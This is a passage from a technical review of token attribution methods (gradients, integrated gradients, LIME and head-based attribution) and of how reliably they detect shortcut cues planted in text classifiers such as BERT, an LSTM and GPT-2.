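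For the cue with gradient (3, −3), gradient times input gives a score of 6 if the embedding is (1, −1) and 0 if it is (1, 1). The score of 0 means that, to a first approximation, shrinking the embedding to a zero vector would not change the logit. But by the same approximation, swapping the word for one with the embedding (0, 2) would lower the logit by about 6. A word with a score of zero can therefore still make a difference compared with another word.

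### Signed and unsigned scores

Gradient times input can be negative, unlike a norm. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) keep the sign in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, so that positive scores mark support for the prediction and negative scores mark evidence against it. If a model labels "great acting, dreadful plot" as negative, a signed method can rank "dreadful" at the top and "great" at the bottom. An unsigned method may rank both near the top without showing which way each word pushed the prediction.

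The sign of a word's attribution score is meaningful only relative to a particular label. In NLI, "not" may raise the score for contradiction and lower the score for entailment. Han and colleagues explain the label the model chose, while Li and colleagues used the correct label. These labels differ only when the model makes a mistake, and developers often want to explain mistakes.

Some ways of simplifying signed scores can hide a cue. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) scored the words of texts for a RoBERTa model that measures agency, meaning a focus on goals and achievement. For display, the researchers set to zero every score whose sign disagreed with the overall prediction. In a sentence containing "are not lazy", the word "not" had most of the score, so they merged it with its grammatical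 neighbours. This makes sense for readers who want to know which phrase expresses agency, but it would remove the evidence for someone who suspects that a model has attached a label to "not" itself.

### Integrated gradients

Gradients also fail when a cue is so strong that the output has levelled off. Let c be the strength of a cue, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present, and let the model's probability be σ(6c). The probability rises from 0.500 at c = 0 to 0.998 at c = 1, so the cue is responsible for nearly half of the probability scale. But the slope at c = 1 is

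6 × σ(6) × (1 − σ(6)) ≈ 0.015.

Making the cue slightly weaker would hardly change the prediction, and the gradient measures nothing else. Researchers call this problem saturation.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as the solution. The method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, and it follows a straight line from the baseline to the real text:

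IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

F is the output to explain, either the logit or the probability. The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the text at α = 1. In between, each token's embedding is a mixture of the two. The integral is the average gradient between the baseline and the text, and its dot product with x_i − x′_i gives one signed score per token.

By the chain rule, the integrands for all the tokens, each multiplied by its x_i − x′_i, add up to the rate at which F changes as α grows. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so

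IG_1 + … + IG_n = F(x) − F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. The saturation example has only one cue, so that cue gets the whole difference, σ(6) − σ(0) ≈ 0.50.

Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points. The sum below uses the points 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, as in the original paper. The estimates are for the same cue, whose exact score is 0.498.

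| Steps (m) | Estimated score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.311 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.460 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.490 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 0.495 | 0.5% |

With one step and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input. By completeness, the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so users can check the total and increase the number of steps, m, if the two don't match. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Aghababaei and colleagues tried between 50 and 1,000 steps and found that the error shrank little beyond 300. The number of steps made almost no difference to how much the model's output changed when they removed the top-scoring words, so an error in the total evidently doesn't have to change the ranking much.

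Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since the second is never the smaller one. Another method, which averages each input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

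They nevertheless argued that only the straight path satisfies a few reasonable axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it offers four repaired sets of axioms. The repair is of limited help in finding artifacts, because completeness holds for any baseline and so can't show which baseline is right for text.

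### Probabilities or logits

A user of gradients also has to decide whether to explain the logit or the probability. For plain gradients in a two-label classifier, the choice cannot change the ranking within a text. By the chain rule,

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) × ∂f/∂x_i.

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid at this text's logit. It is positive and the same for every token, so it rescales all the scores equally, whether each score is the mean of the gradient, its norm or gradient times input.

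Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points on the path from the baseline to the input. When the output is a probability, early parts of the path, where the probability is still near 0.5, count for more because the sigmoid is steeper there. Suppose the baseline has a logit of 0. Cue A raises the logit to 2 in the first half of the path and then adds nothing more, and cue B raises it from 2 to 5 in the second half.

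| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the logit | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient of the probability | 0 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients of the logit | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients of the probability | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Word B adds more to the logit than word A, but A raises the probability more, from 50% to 88%, and B then raises it only to 99%. The two measures therefore rank the words differently, though both rankings describe the model correctly. Bastings and colleagues tested attribution to the logit and to the probability on two-label tasks with planted cues. Among the gradient-based methods, only integrated gradients gave clearly different results for the two.

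The argument about a common factor does not carry over to the three labels of NLI. There, the gradient of one label's probability is

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂f_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k ∂f_k/∂x_i),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The second term differs from token to token. A word that raises the logits of all three labels equally has a large logit gradient but no effect on any probability, so even plain gradients can rank the words of an NLI pair in two ways.

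### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, does not need gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier that returns a probability. For a text with d distinct words, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random number s between 1 and d, and remove s randomly chosen words.
2. Record which words remain, with z_j = 1 if word j is still there and z_j = 0 if not.
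3. Run the classifier on the shortened text and note the probability p of the label.
4. Give the shortened text a weight π, which is smaller the more words are missing.
5. After many repetitions, choose the coefficients b that minimise the sum of π × (p − b_0 − b_1z_1 − … − b_dz_d)².

The coefficient b_j is the signed score of word j. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to K words, which they select with a sparse regression before fitting the final coefficients. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) reports that the published software by default draws 5,000 shortened texts and fits the coefficients with a slight penalty on large values. The software removes all occurrences of a word together, so a review that uses "good" ten times gets one score for all ten.

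The weight depends only on the share of words removed:

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) ).

The default width ν is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100. A text with a tenth of its words removed gets a weight of 0.98, one with half removed gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths removed gets 0.02. LIME removes about half of the words on average, so its "local" samples include many texts that read like fragments, and a word's score partly reflects how the classifier treats those texts.

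Changing the width can change the sign of a score. For one restaurant review, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" counted against the prediction at ν = 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had already studied LIME for tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer*. They proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient when the model is linear, but poor settings can make LIME miss important features.

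### Cues that need two words

LIME's linear model has no term for combinations of words. Consider a planted cue of two tokens, where the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each word stays in the text half of the time, independently of the other, and all samples have equal weight. The coefficient of the first word is then the covariance of z_1 and the output, divided by the variance of z_1:

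b_1 = (1/4 − 1/2 × 1/4) / (1/4) = 1/2.

The second word also gets 1/2, and the intercept is −1/4. The linear model predicts 0.75 when both words are present, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is, while the correct values are 1, 0 and 0. Two different rules produce the same word scores.

| Rule | Score of each word | Intercept | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words are necessary | 0.5 | −0.25 | 67% |
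| Either word is enough | 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Each word adds one half | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

The highlighted words alone are not enough to tell these rules apart. The linear model's poor fit in the first two rows is a warning sign, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting the fit, but it would not show which of the two rules the classifier is using.

LIME's real sampling gives nearly the same answer. For a long text and a very wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's approximations imply that a cue consisting of p words, all of them necessary, gives each word a score of about

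6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

The score is 1 for a single word and 0.5 for each of two words. If a model relied entirely on the four words "3 out of 10", each would score about 0.2. If the model added other effects to that of the phrase, a single unrelated word that shifted the output by 0.3 would rank above all four.

Integrated gradients also fails to distinguish the three rules. Let c_1 and c_2 be the strengths of the two words, and let the output be c_1 × c_2 for the first rule, c_1 + c_2 − c_1 × c_2 for the second, and the average of those two outputs for the third. Starting from zero, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 under all three rules. Plain gradients do differ, giving each word 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Either word is enough under the second rule, so making one slightly weaker has no effect and the gradient misses both.

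### What replaces a missing word

All of these methods except plain gradients compare a word with its absence, but text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding vector. They note that it doesn't correspond to any real text, but training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so they treat zero as the extreme case of an unimportant word.

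Models like BERT have special tokens that could also serve as the baseline: a mask token, which hides words during pretraining, a padding token, which fills up short texts, and an unknown-word token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) favours the mask token because pretraining uses it in place of all sorts of words, which should leave it about equally close to each of them. It argues that the padding token is untrained and might happen to lie close to a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but suggests that training may have altered the padding token. In its measurements with 25 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 for a baseline of mask tokens and 0.80 for one of padding tokens. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither baseline was neutral.

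These measurements use a baseline whose output is near zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. In a two-label classifier, this works well for logits, where zero means the model is undecided. A probability near zero would mean the model confidently assigns the baseline to the other label, and the scores would then explain the change from one confident prediction to the other.

The best baseline differed between two studies. Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines on their RoBERTa model and chose zero vectors. The mask token did worst in their tests, which removed the top-scoring words or kept only those words, though the differences were small. Bastings and colleagues mostly got better results with the mask token when they looked for planted cues in BERT. Because the teams used different models and tests, a developer can't safely copy either team's choice.

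A token that is identical to its baseline always scores zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero. Both teams deliberately leave the markers at the start and end of a text unchanged in the baseline so that they score zero. A token can also score zero by accident, for example when the baseline consists of unknown-word tokens and a rare name in the text is represented by the same token. The name then scores zero no matter how much the model relies on it.

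LIME's users also have to choose how to remove words. The original method deletes them, while Bastings and colleagues also tried replacing them with the mask token or the unknown-word token. They suspect that the unknown-word token works better because, unlike the mask token, it occurs during fine-tuning. Deletion causes a problem in NLI because removing "not" from a hypothesis often leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so a model that handles negation correctly should change its answer.

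Integrated gradients also uses the network's gradients at points between the baseline and the text, and these may have little to do with its behaviour on language. An embedding halfway between the mask token and "nobody", for example, isn't a word. Discretized integrated gradients follows a path through the embeddings of real words instead, but takes considerably more computing time. Sequential integrated gradients replaces one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text intact, which keeps the context realistic but loses completeness. In Aghababaei and colleagues' tests, the sequential method took 4.7 seconds per short text instead of 0.45, and it improved only one measure, on texts of up to ten tokens.

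Integrated gradients has a better-founded baseline in some newer models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked text. During training, anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked, so a fully masked passage is a familiar input. The more common autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, have no trained state for a missing word, and zero vectors or padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. Madsen and colleagues write that the whole path from the masked passage to the original text consists of states the model was trained on, but this seems true only of the two ends. Training either replaces a token with the mask token or leaves it alone. It never mixes the two embeddings, while nearly all of the points in the integral are such mixtures.

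## How often do the methods find a cue that was planted?

The settings of a token attribution method can change which word it ranks first, and planting a cue makes it possible to check which settings rank the right word first. An early test gave poor results. In the 2021 preprint of their study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues added the word "dragon" or "lizard" to 30% of the training examples in SST, the film-review sentences that SST-2 is drawn from, choosing the word according to the sentence's sentiment. They trained a BERT classifier on the altered data and scored the words with gradients and integrated gradients. Gradients ranked the planted word first in 12.1% of cases, and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

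Random scores would rank the animal first about 6% of the time, since the sentences have around 20 tokens. A developer who looked only at the highest-scoring word would have missed the animal about seven times out of eight. The published version of the study omits this test, but Bastings and colleagues, who found planted cues in BERT almost every time with one simple method, discuss the result and attribute it to poor settings, which is probably only part of the explanation.

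### Making the model use the cue

A low hit rate can mean that the method missed a word the model relied on, or that the model never relied on the word. The animal test can't distinguish between these cases, because other words in the sentence may be enough to classify it. For example, if "dragon" is correlated with the positive label, a model could still classify "a charming and fun dragon movie" correctly from "charming" and "fun" alone, without having learned to use "dragon".

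Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that a model can disregard an added feature, even one that matches the label perfectly, if the original features are good enough. They found that a model trained on an earlier image dataset, in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds, could be accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. The dataset's creators, by contrast, had argued that a correct attribution should highlight only the background.

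Their remedy is to make the original features less useful. With two labels, each example keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. Only then do the researchers add a cue that matches the new label. A model that ignores the cue can expect to be right at most

max(r, 1 − r)

of the time. At r = 0.5 this is 50%, so a model that does much better must be using the cue. Whether it does still needs checking. Of 100 image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained with r = 0.5, only 70 got more than 95% of the test images right.

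Bastings and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. One in six of their training examples is planted, and in those examples only the invented tokens indicate the label. When a cue has two tokens, they also insert one of them into some of the original examples without changing the labels, so that the model learns that one token alone does not indicate the label.

The cue can be a single token, a token in context (which counts only if another invented token is also in the text) or an ordered pair of tokens. The blog post *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), by study co-authors Filippova and Ebert, gives an example of the ordered pair. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea", while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label, 1.

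The researchers planted each type of cue in SST-2, IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM on each of the nine combinations of cue and dataset. On test texts with the complete cue, models trained with the cue were almost always right, while models trained without it performed at chance. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models had learned the cue in addition to the real task.

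Because the cue sets the label at random, it contradicts the original label in about half of the planted texts, where the model has to follow the cue to predict the label correctly. In the other half, words like "charming" agree with the cue and might also contribute to the prediction, in which case it would be unfair to expect a perfect ranking. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

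The planted test texts all contain the complete cue, so a model that reacted only to the first invented token in an ordered pair would also score 100%. The lone tokens in the training data should discourage this, but Bastings and colleagues don't report accuracy on texts with a lone token. If a model did ignore the second token, a low rank for that token would be correct. The LIME results suggest that this was not common. LIME measures how the model's output changes when words are removed, and on SST-2 it ranked both tokens of the pair at the top for at least 70% of the LSTM's texts.

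### Precision by method and model

The main measure is precision@k, the share of the k highest-scored tokens that belong to a planted cue of k tokens. For a single-token cue, this is how often the cue ranks first, so it is comparable to the 12.1% and 13.5% in the animal test. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets, and the last column averages all nine combinations. The integrated gradients results use 1,000 steps and the setting that worked best overall for each architecture. LIME used 3,000 altered texts, with missing words replaced by the unknown-word token.

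| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.98 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 | 0.42 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 | 0.44 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients (mask baseline, logit) | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.66 |
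| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.61 |
| LSTM | Gradient, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 | 0.35 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients (zero baseline, logit) | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.79–0.95 | 0.88 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.85 |

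For BERT, the simplest method, the L2 norm of the gradient, performed best by a wide margin. It found nearly every planted token, and its worst result was 0.87, on IMDB's long reviews. Bastings and colleagues recommend it over more complex methods for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines a BERT classifier's output.

The recommendation doesn't apply to the LSTM, for which the norm usually found only one token of a two-token cue. Gradient times input, one of the worst methods for BERT, found every single-token cue in the LSTM. LIME is the only method in the table that averaged more than 0.8 on both architectures, though it never had the best average. That makes it a reasonable choice for a model that resembles neither BERT nor the LSTM, but it is slow because it runs the classifier thousands of times per text.

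Finding a single-token cue is also weak evidence that a method will find longer ones. On the LSTM's IMDB reviews, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue became a token in context. In their blog post, Filippova and Ebert call single-token cues an easy task for these methods. That is true of LIME and of most methods on the LSTM, but gradient times input on BERT missed the single token in 71% of SST-2 texts.

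### How far down the missing tokens are

A precision of 0.5 on a two-token cue can mean that the method finds both tokens in half of the texts or one token in every text. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranked list of tokens a reader has to go, on average, to find the whole cue. A perfect method has a mean rank of 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. On IMDB with a token in context, precision and mean rank give quite different impressions.

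| Method | BERT, precision | BERT, mean rank | LSTM, precision | LSTM, mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87 | 2 | 0.50 | 22 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 214 | 0.35 | 212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | 109 | 0.67 | 118 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 97 | 0.66 | 82 |
| Random scores | – | – | 0.01 | 161 |

The L2 norm had a precision of 0.87 in BERT, which means that about a quarter of the texts had a cue token outside the top two. Its mean rank still rounded to 2, so the missed token was usually third or fourth. LIME's precision was only ten points lower, but its mean rank was 97, so its misses were much worse.

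On the LSTM, the norm had lower precision than integrated gradients and LIME but a better mean rank. A reader would have found the whole cue within the norm's first 22 tokens on average, compared with 118 for integrated gradients and 82 for LIME. The sign of the scores may explain much of this difference. A signed method ranks a cue token behind every irrelevant word if it gives the token a strongly negative score, which can't happen with a norm. Gradient times input did worse than random scores here, which is hard to do without giving an important token the wrong sign.

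The norm's worst precision on the LSTM was 0.37, for a single token in Toxicity. This also looks less serious given that the cue's mean rank was 2. The cue usually ranked second or third, so someone who reads the top five words would hardly notice the difference.

### Which settings matter

The L1 and L2 norms gave the same precision for BERT. Taking the gradient of the logit or of the probability also made no difference to either norm, as expected, since the two gradients differ only by a factor of p(1 − p) that is the same for every token. Increasing the steps of integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 helped noticeably only for BERT when the method attributed the probability and the planted cue was a token in context. In that case, precision on IMDB rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

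The baseline for integrated gradients mattered a great deal. The table shows precision for BERT with a single-token cue.

| Baseline | Output explained | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask token | Logit | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Mask token | Probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Zero vector | Either | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Padding token | Logit | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Padding token | Probability | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

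The padding token has the highest precision on SST-2 and the lowest on IMDB, so someone who tuned the method on SST-2 alone would choose it. Even on SST-2, it fails for other cues. For the ordered pair, its precision was 0.14 with logits and 0.10 with probabilities, about the same as random scores.

LIME did worse with too few altered texts. With 100, it found 67% of the single tokens in Toxicity for BERT, compared with 98% for 1,000 and 100% for 3,000. On IMDB's ordered pair, precision rose from 0.44 to 0.70 between 100 and 1,000 and then barely changed. One hundred predictions are too few to fit separate coefficients for the words of a review with more than 200 tokens. The way words were removed also mattered. On SST-2 with a token in context, BERT's precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. But deletion was best for the LSTM on Toxicity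 with the same type of cue, at 0.96 compared with 0.85.

### Why averages and products fail in BERT

The mean gradient did poorly in BERT. It usually gave the cue an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign. With a single-token cue in IMDB, it ranked the cue first in 41% of the reviews. If the cue's rank had been random in the other reviews, its average rank over all reviews would have been about 75, but it was 132. So when the cue was not first, it must have been near the bottom, at about 220 on average.

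Rounding errors would produce this, and after BERT's normalisation step they may be the only difference between the tokens' means. The errors are larger where the gradient is larger, so the cue gets an extreme score with an arbitrary sign.

Logits and probabilities should give the same ranking for BERT's mean gradients too, but they didn't. Precision on IMDB with a token in context was 0.38 for logits and 0.34 for probabilities, and the mean rank of the single token in Toxicity was 48 and 43, respectively. The model can't have caused these differences. Rounding also fits these numbers well, though Bastings and colleagues don't discuss it.

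Normalisation also undermines gradient times input, for a different reason. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what happens to the scores as they pass backwards through a normalisation step:

total score before the step = ε / (ε + V) × total score after it.

V is the variance of the numbers that the step normalises, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is a millionth of V, only about a millionth of the total remains. This is because gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking an embedding, but normalisation restores every embedding to a standard size, so shrinking it a little has almost no effect.

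The same argument probably explains an odd result from Bastings and colleagues. For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations, with 100 or 1,000 steps and with logits or probabilities. A path to the zero vector only makes the embeddings smaller. If f(αx) = f(x) for every α above zero, then the gradient at αx is 1/α times the gradient at x, so every point on the path gives the same token ranking and extra steps don't change it. A path to the mask token also changes the direction of the embeddings, which may be why that baseline did better. Gradient times input worked on the LSTM, which had no normalisation step.

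Gradient times input can still beat a random ordering in such networks. Ali and colleagues began with texts made of unknown-word tokens and restored the real words in order of their scores, measuring how quickly the probability of the correct label rose. On SST-2, gradient times input scored 0.847, a random order scored 0.664, and their corrected version of the method scored 0.908. The correction is easy to implement, because it only treats the normalising factor and the attention weights (which determine how much each token draws on the others) as constants when computing the gradient. Bastings and colleagues did not test the corrected version, so its precision on their planted cues is unknown.

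### Do the settings explain the animal test?

Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged their gradients because an average keeps its sign and a norm does not. They also cited evidence that averaging works, from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. That study combined up to five measures into a score between 0 and 1, including agreement with words that people had highlighted and the drop in performance after masking the top-scored words. These are its results for BERT:

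| Method | Reduction | SNLI with highlights | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Gradient | L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient times input | Mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient times input | L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |

The citation is fair for plain gradients, where the mean did about as well as the norm, but for products of gradient and input, the mean was among the worst options. One possible reason for the difference is that some attribution software takes the absolute value of plain gradients by default. The mean is then the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, which would explain its good results. If that happened here, the study by Atanasova and colleagues does not support averaging signed gradients.

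Bastings and colleagues are right that the mean was a bad choice, but their own results don't quite support their claim that it explains the 12% to 13%. In their SST-2 test with a single token, BERT's mean gradient still ranked the cue first 41% to 43% of the time, more than three times as often as in the animal test.

Averaging is an even weaker explanation for integrated gradients. The method produces one product per dimension, and averaging these products only divides their sum by the number of dimensions. It therefore ranks the words exactly as the usual dot product does, so it can't account for the shortfall. Bastings and colleagues tested the dot product, and their lowest precision for logits on the same dataset and cue type was 0.29, with the zero baseline. A poor baseline could account for some of the shortfall.

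The rest may come from the cue itself, since the animals always agreed with the sentiment. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report 90.3% accuracy for their model, but not whether removing the animal changed its predictions. For a rough calculation, suppose a method finds the animal at the rate Bastings and colleagues measured whenever the model relies on it, and at the random rate of 6% otherwise. Mean gradients would then score 12.1% if the model relied on the animal in about 17% of sentences. For integrated gradients with a zero baseline, a score of 13.5% implies about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two tests used different words and different trained models. The model may also have relied on the animals nearly all the time, since a perfectly reliable word is easy to learn. Scoring the same model with the L2 norm, and deleting the animals to see which predictions change,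 would settle how often it relied on them.

A method with a 12% hit rate may still be useful. In 1,000 sentences that each contain one of the animals, it would rank "dragon" or "lizard" first about 120 times. Few ordinary sentiment words occur that often in 1,000 short sentences, so the animals would probably stand out in a list of the words most often ranked first. In their blog post, Filippova and Ebert suggest adding up scores over many texts for much the same purpose. Precision on single texts matters most for explaining one prediction.

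### What the planted cues leave open

Bastings and colleagues based each result on one trained model and one run per combination. The gap between 0.98 and 0.42 is too consistent across nine combinations to be luck, but a difference of a few points between two settings of LIME could easily disappear with another random seed.

The tasks were all in English, with two labels and one text per example. NLI has three labels and two texts per example, and some of its best-known cues involve both texts. In their blog post, Filippova and Ebert recommend the L2 norm only for classifiers with a single input, and say anyone interested in overlap or syntax should repeat the whole procedure for those cues.

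The invented tokens could also have made the gradient norm look better at finding planted cues than it is. Normalisation divides an embedding by its spread, so a token with a small embedding gets a larger gradient, other things being equal. Tokens that are new to BERT's vocabulary were not pretrained, and their embeddings may differ in size from those of ordinary words. If their embeddings were smaller, these tokens would have scored higher on the gradient norm whether or not the model relied on them.

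The data already include a control for this, because some of the original examples contain a lone token that should have no effect on the label. A good method should rank that token low. Zhou and colleagues ask for evidence that a method highlights what the model needs and evidence that it doesn't highlight what carries no information. Bastings and colleagues report only the first kind. Using familiar words as the cue would avoid the problem of new embeddings. A later study, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), uses actors' names and also compares integrated gradients and LIME with a new method.

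Finally, the planted cues determined the label completely, which real cues rarely do, so training strongly favored relying on them. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted terms of varying strength in Yelp reviews and scored them with SHAP, another token attribution method. When the strength of a single-term cue fell from 1 to 0.8, its average score for the top rating in a BERT model fell from 1.58 to 0.53. Many more ordinary words can outrank a cue with a third of the score.

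## Do the results hold for weaker cues and for generative language models?

Bastings and colleagues planted cues that were common and perfectly reliable. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested much weaker cues, using GPT-2, a generative language model from 2019, instead of BERT or an LSTM.

### Actor names in film reviews

Their dataset, ActorCorr, is a version of IMDB with interchangeable actors. The researchers found names with an automatic tagger, cut each review down to about two sentences, and turned the names into slots that any other name of the same gender could fill. They then put a "good" actor into a few positive training reviews and a "bad" actor into a few negative ones. They trained separate models for each of four arbitrarily chosen pairs, such as Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

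GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text. To make it a classifier, the researchers put each review into a prompt that offers "A" for negative and "B" for positive, fine-tuned the model, and compared the logits of the two letters. They tested about 10,000 reviews in three versions each. These are the average accuracies of four models trained with the names in 0.3% of the reviews:

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
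|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name that contradicts the review lowers accuracy by 30 points in positive reviews and 36 in negative ones, or 33 on average. (The paper prints its default frequency as 0.03%, but the 72 reviews it reports are about 0.3% of 24,862.) The short texts probably make the names more influential, since two sentences often contain little other evidence. Even with the original actors, the models were right only 77% of the time.

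### Rarer and less reliable names

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the names appeared in training. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on negative reviews when the good actor replaced the original one.

| Good actor | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman | −0.7 | 15.9 | 24.1 | 81.8 |
| Meryl Streep | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |
| Tom Hanks | −0.5 | 0.1 | 41.0 | 70.3 |
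| Cate Blanchett | 7.2 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 73.1 |

At 1%, the models rely almost completely on the name instead of the rest of the review, and label only 1% to 7% of these negative reviews correctly. At 0.1% (about 25 reviews), two of the names have a clear effect and two have practically none. Each number comes from a single training run, so this difference may be due to chance in training rather than to the actors.

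Real cues also tend to appear occasionally with the wrong label. The researchers tested this with names at a frequency of 0.1%. They call the share of a name's appearances that have the expected label its purity. At 80% purity, a name appears in roughly 20 reviews with the expected label and 5 with the other. Contradictory names still lowered accuracy by 4 points on average. Only two of the four pairs had a clear effect at this frequency even with perfect purity, so most of those 4 points may come from one or two models.

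### How the name changes the prediction

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that help turn the actor's name into a label. They ran the model on a review with the bad actor, and again with a neutral name of the same length and gender. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's output with its output from the neutral run. If this changed the gap between the logits of "A" and "B", the component was one of those parts.

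The largest changes came from a few attention heads in the last two layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, taking more from those with a higher attention weight. These heads gave the actor's name more weight than a neutral name and added a vector favouring one label to the last token. A second round of patching showed that the information they picked up came mainly from the first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. So the early part of the network seems to attach extra information to the name, which the late heads use to favour a label.

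GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The information stored at the name therefore can't reflect anything later in the review, which is why the researchers describe the result as a premature decision. However, this pathway explains only part of the effect. When they transferred it alone from the run with the bad actor to a run with a neutral name, they reproduced 11.0 points of the 19.5-point drop that the actor caused in positive reviews, and 11.4 points of the 16.6-point gain in negative ones.

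### From attention heads to word scores

Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) turns this finding into a method for scoring words:

1. Run the model once and calculate how much each attention head's output at the last token changes the gap between the two labels.
2. Keep the heads whose effect exceeds a threshold.
3. For each remaining head and each token, calculate how strongly the information the head would take from that token favours one label.
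4. Multiply this by the head's attention weight for the token, and add up the results over the heads.

As a formula, the score of token i is

HTA_i = Σ A_i × LD(x_i W),

where the sum runs over the selected heads. A_i is the attention weight from the last token to token i, x_i is the token's vector just before the head's layer, and W is the matrix that the head applies to it. LD measures how far the result raises the logit of "A" above that of "B". Suppose a head gives an actor's name a weight of 0.6 and the name has an LD of 4, while "dozed" has a weight of 0.05 and an LD of 6. The name scores 2.4 and "dozed" only 0.3, because the head takes so little from it.

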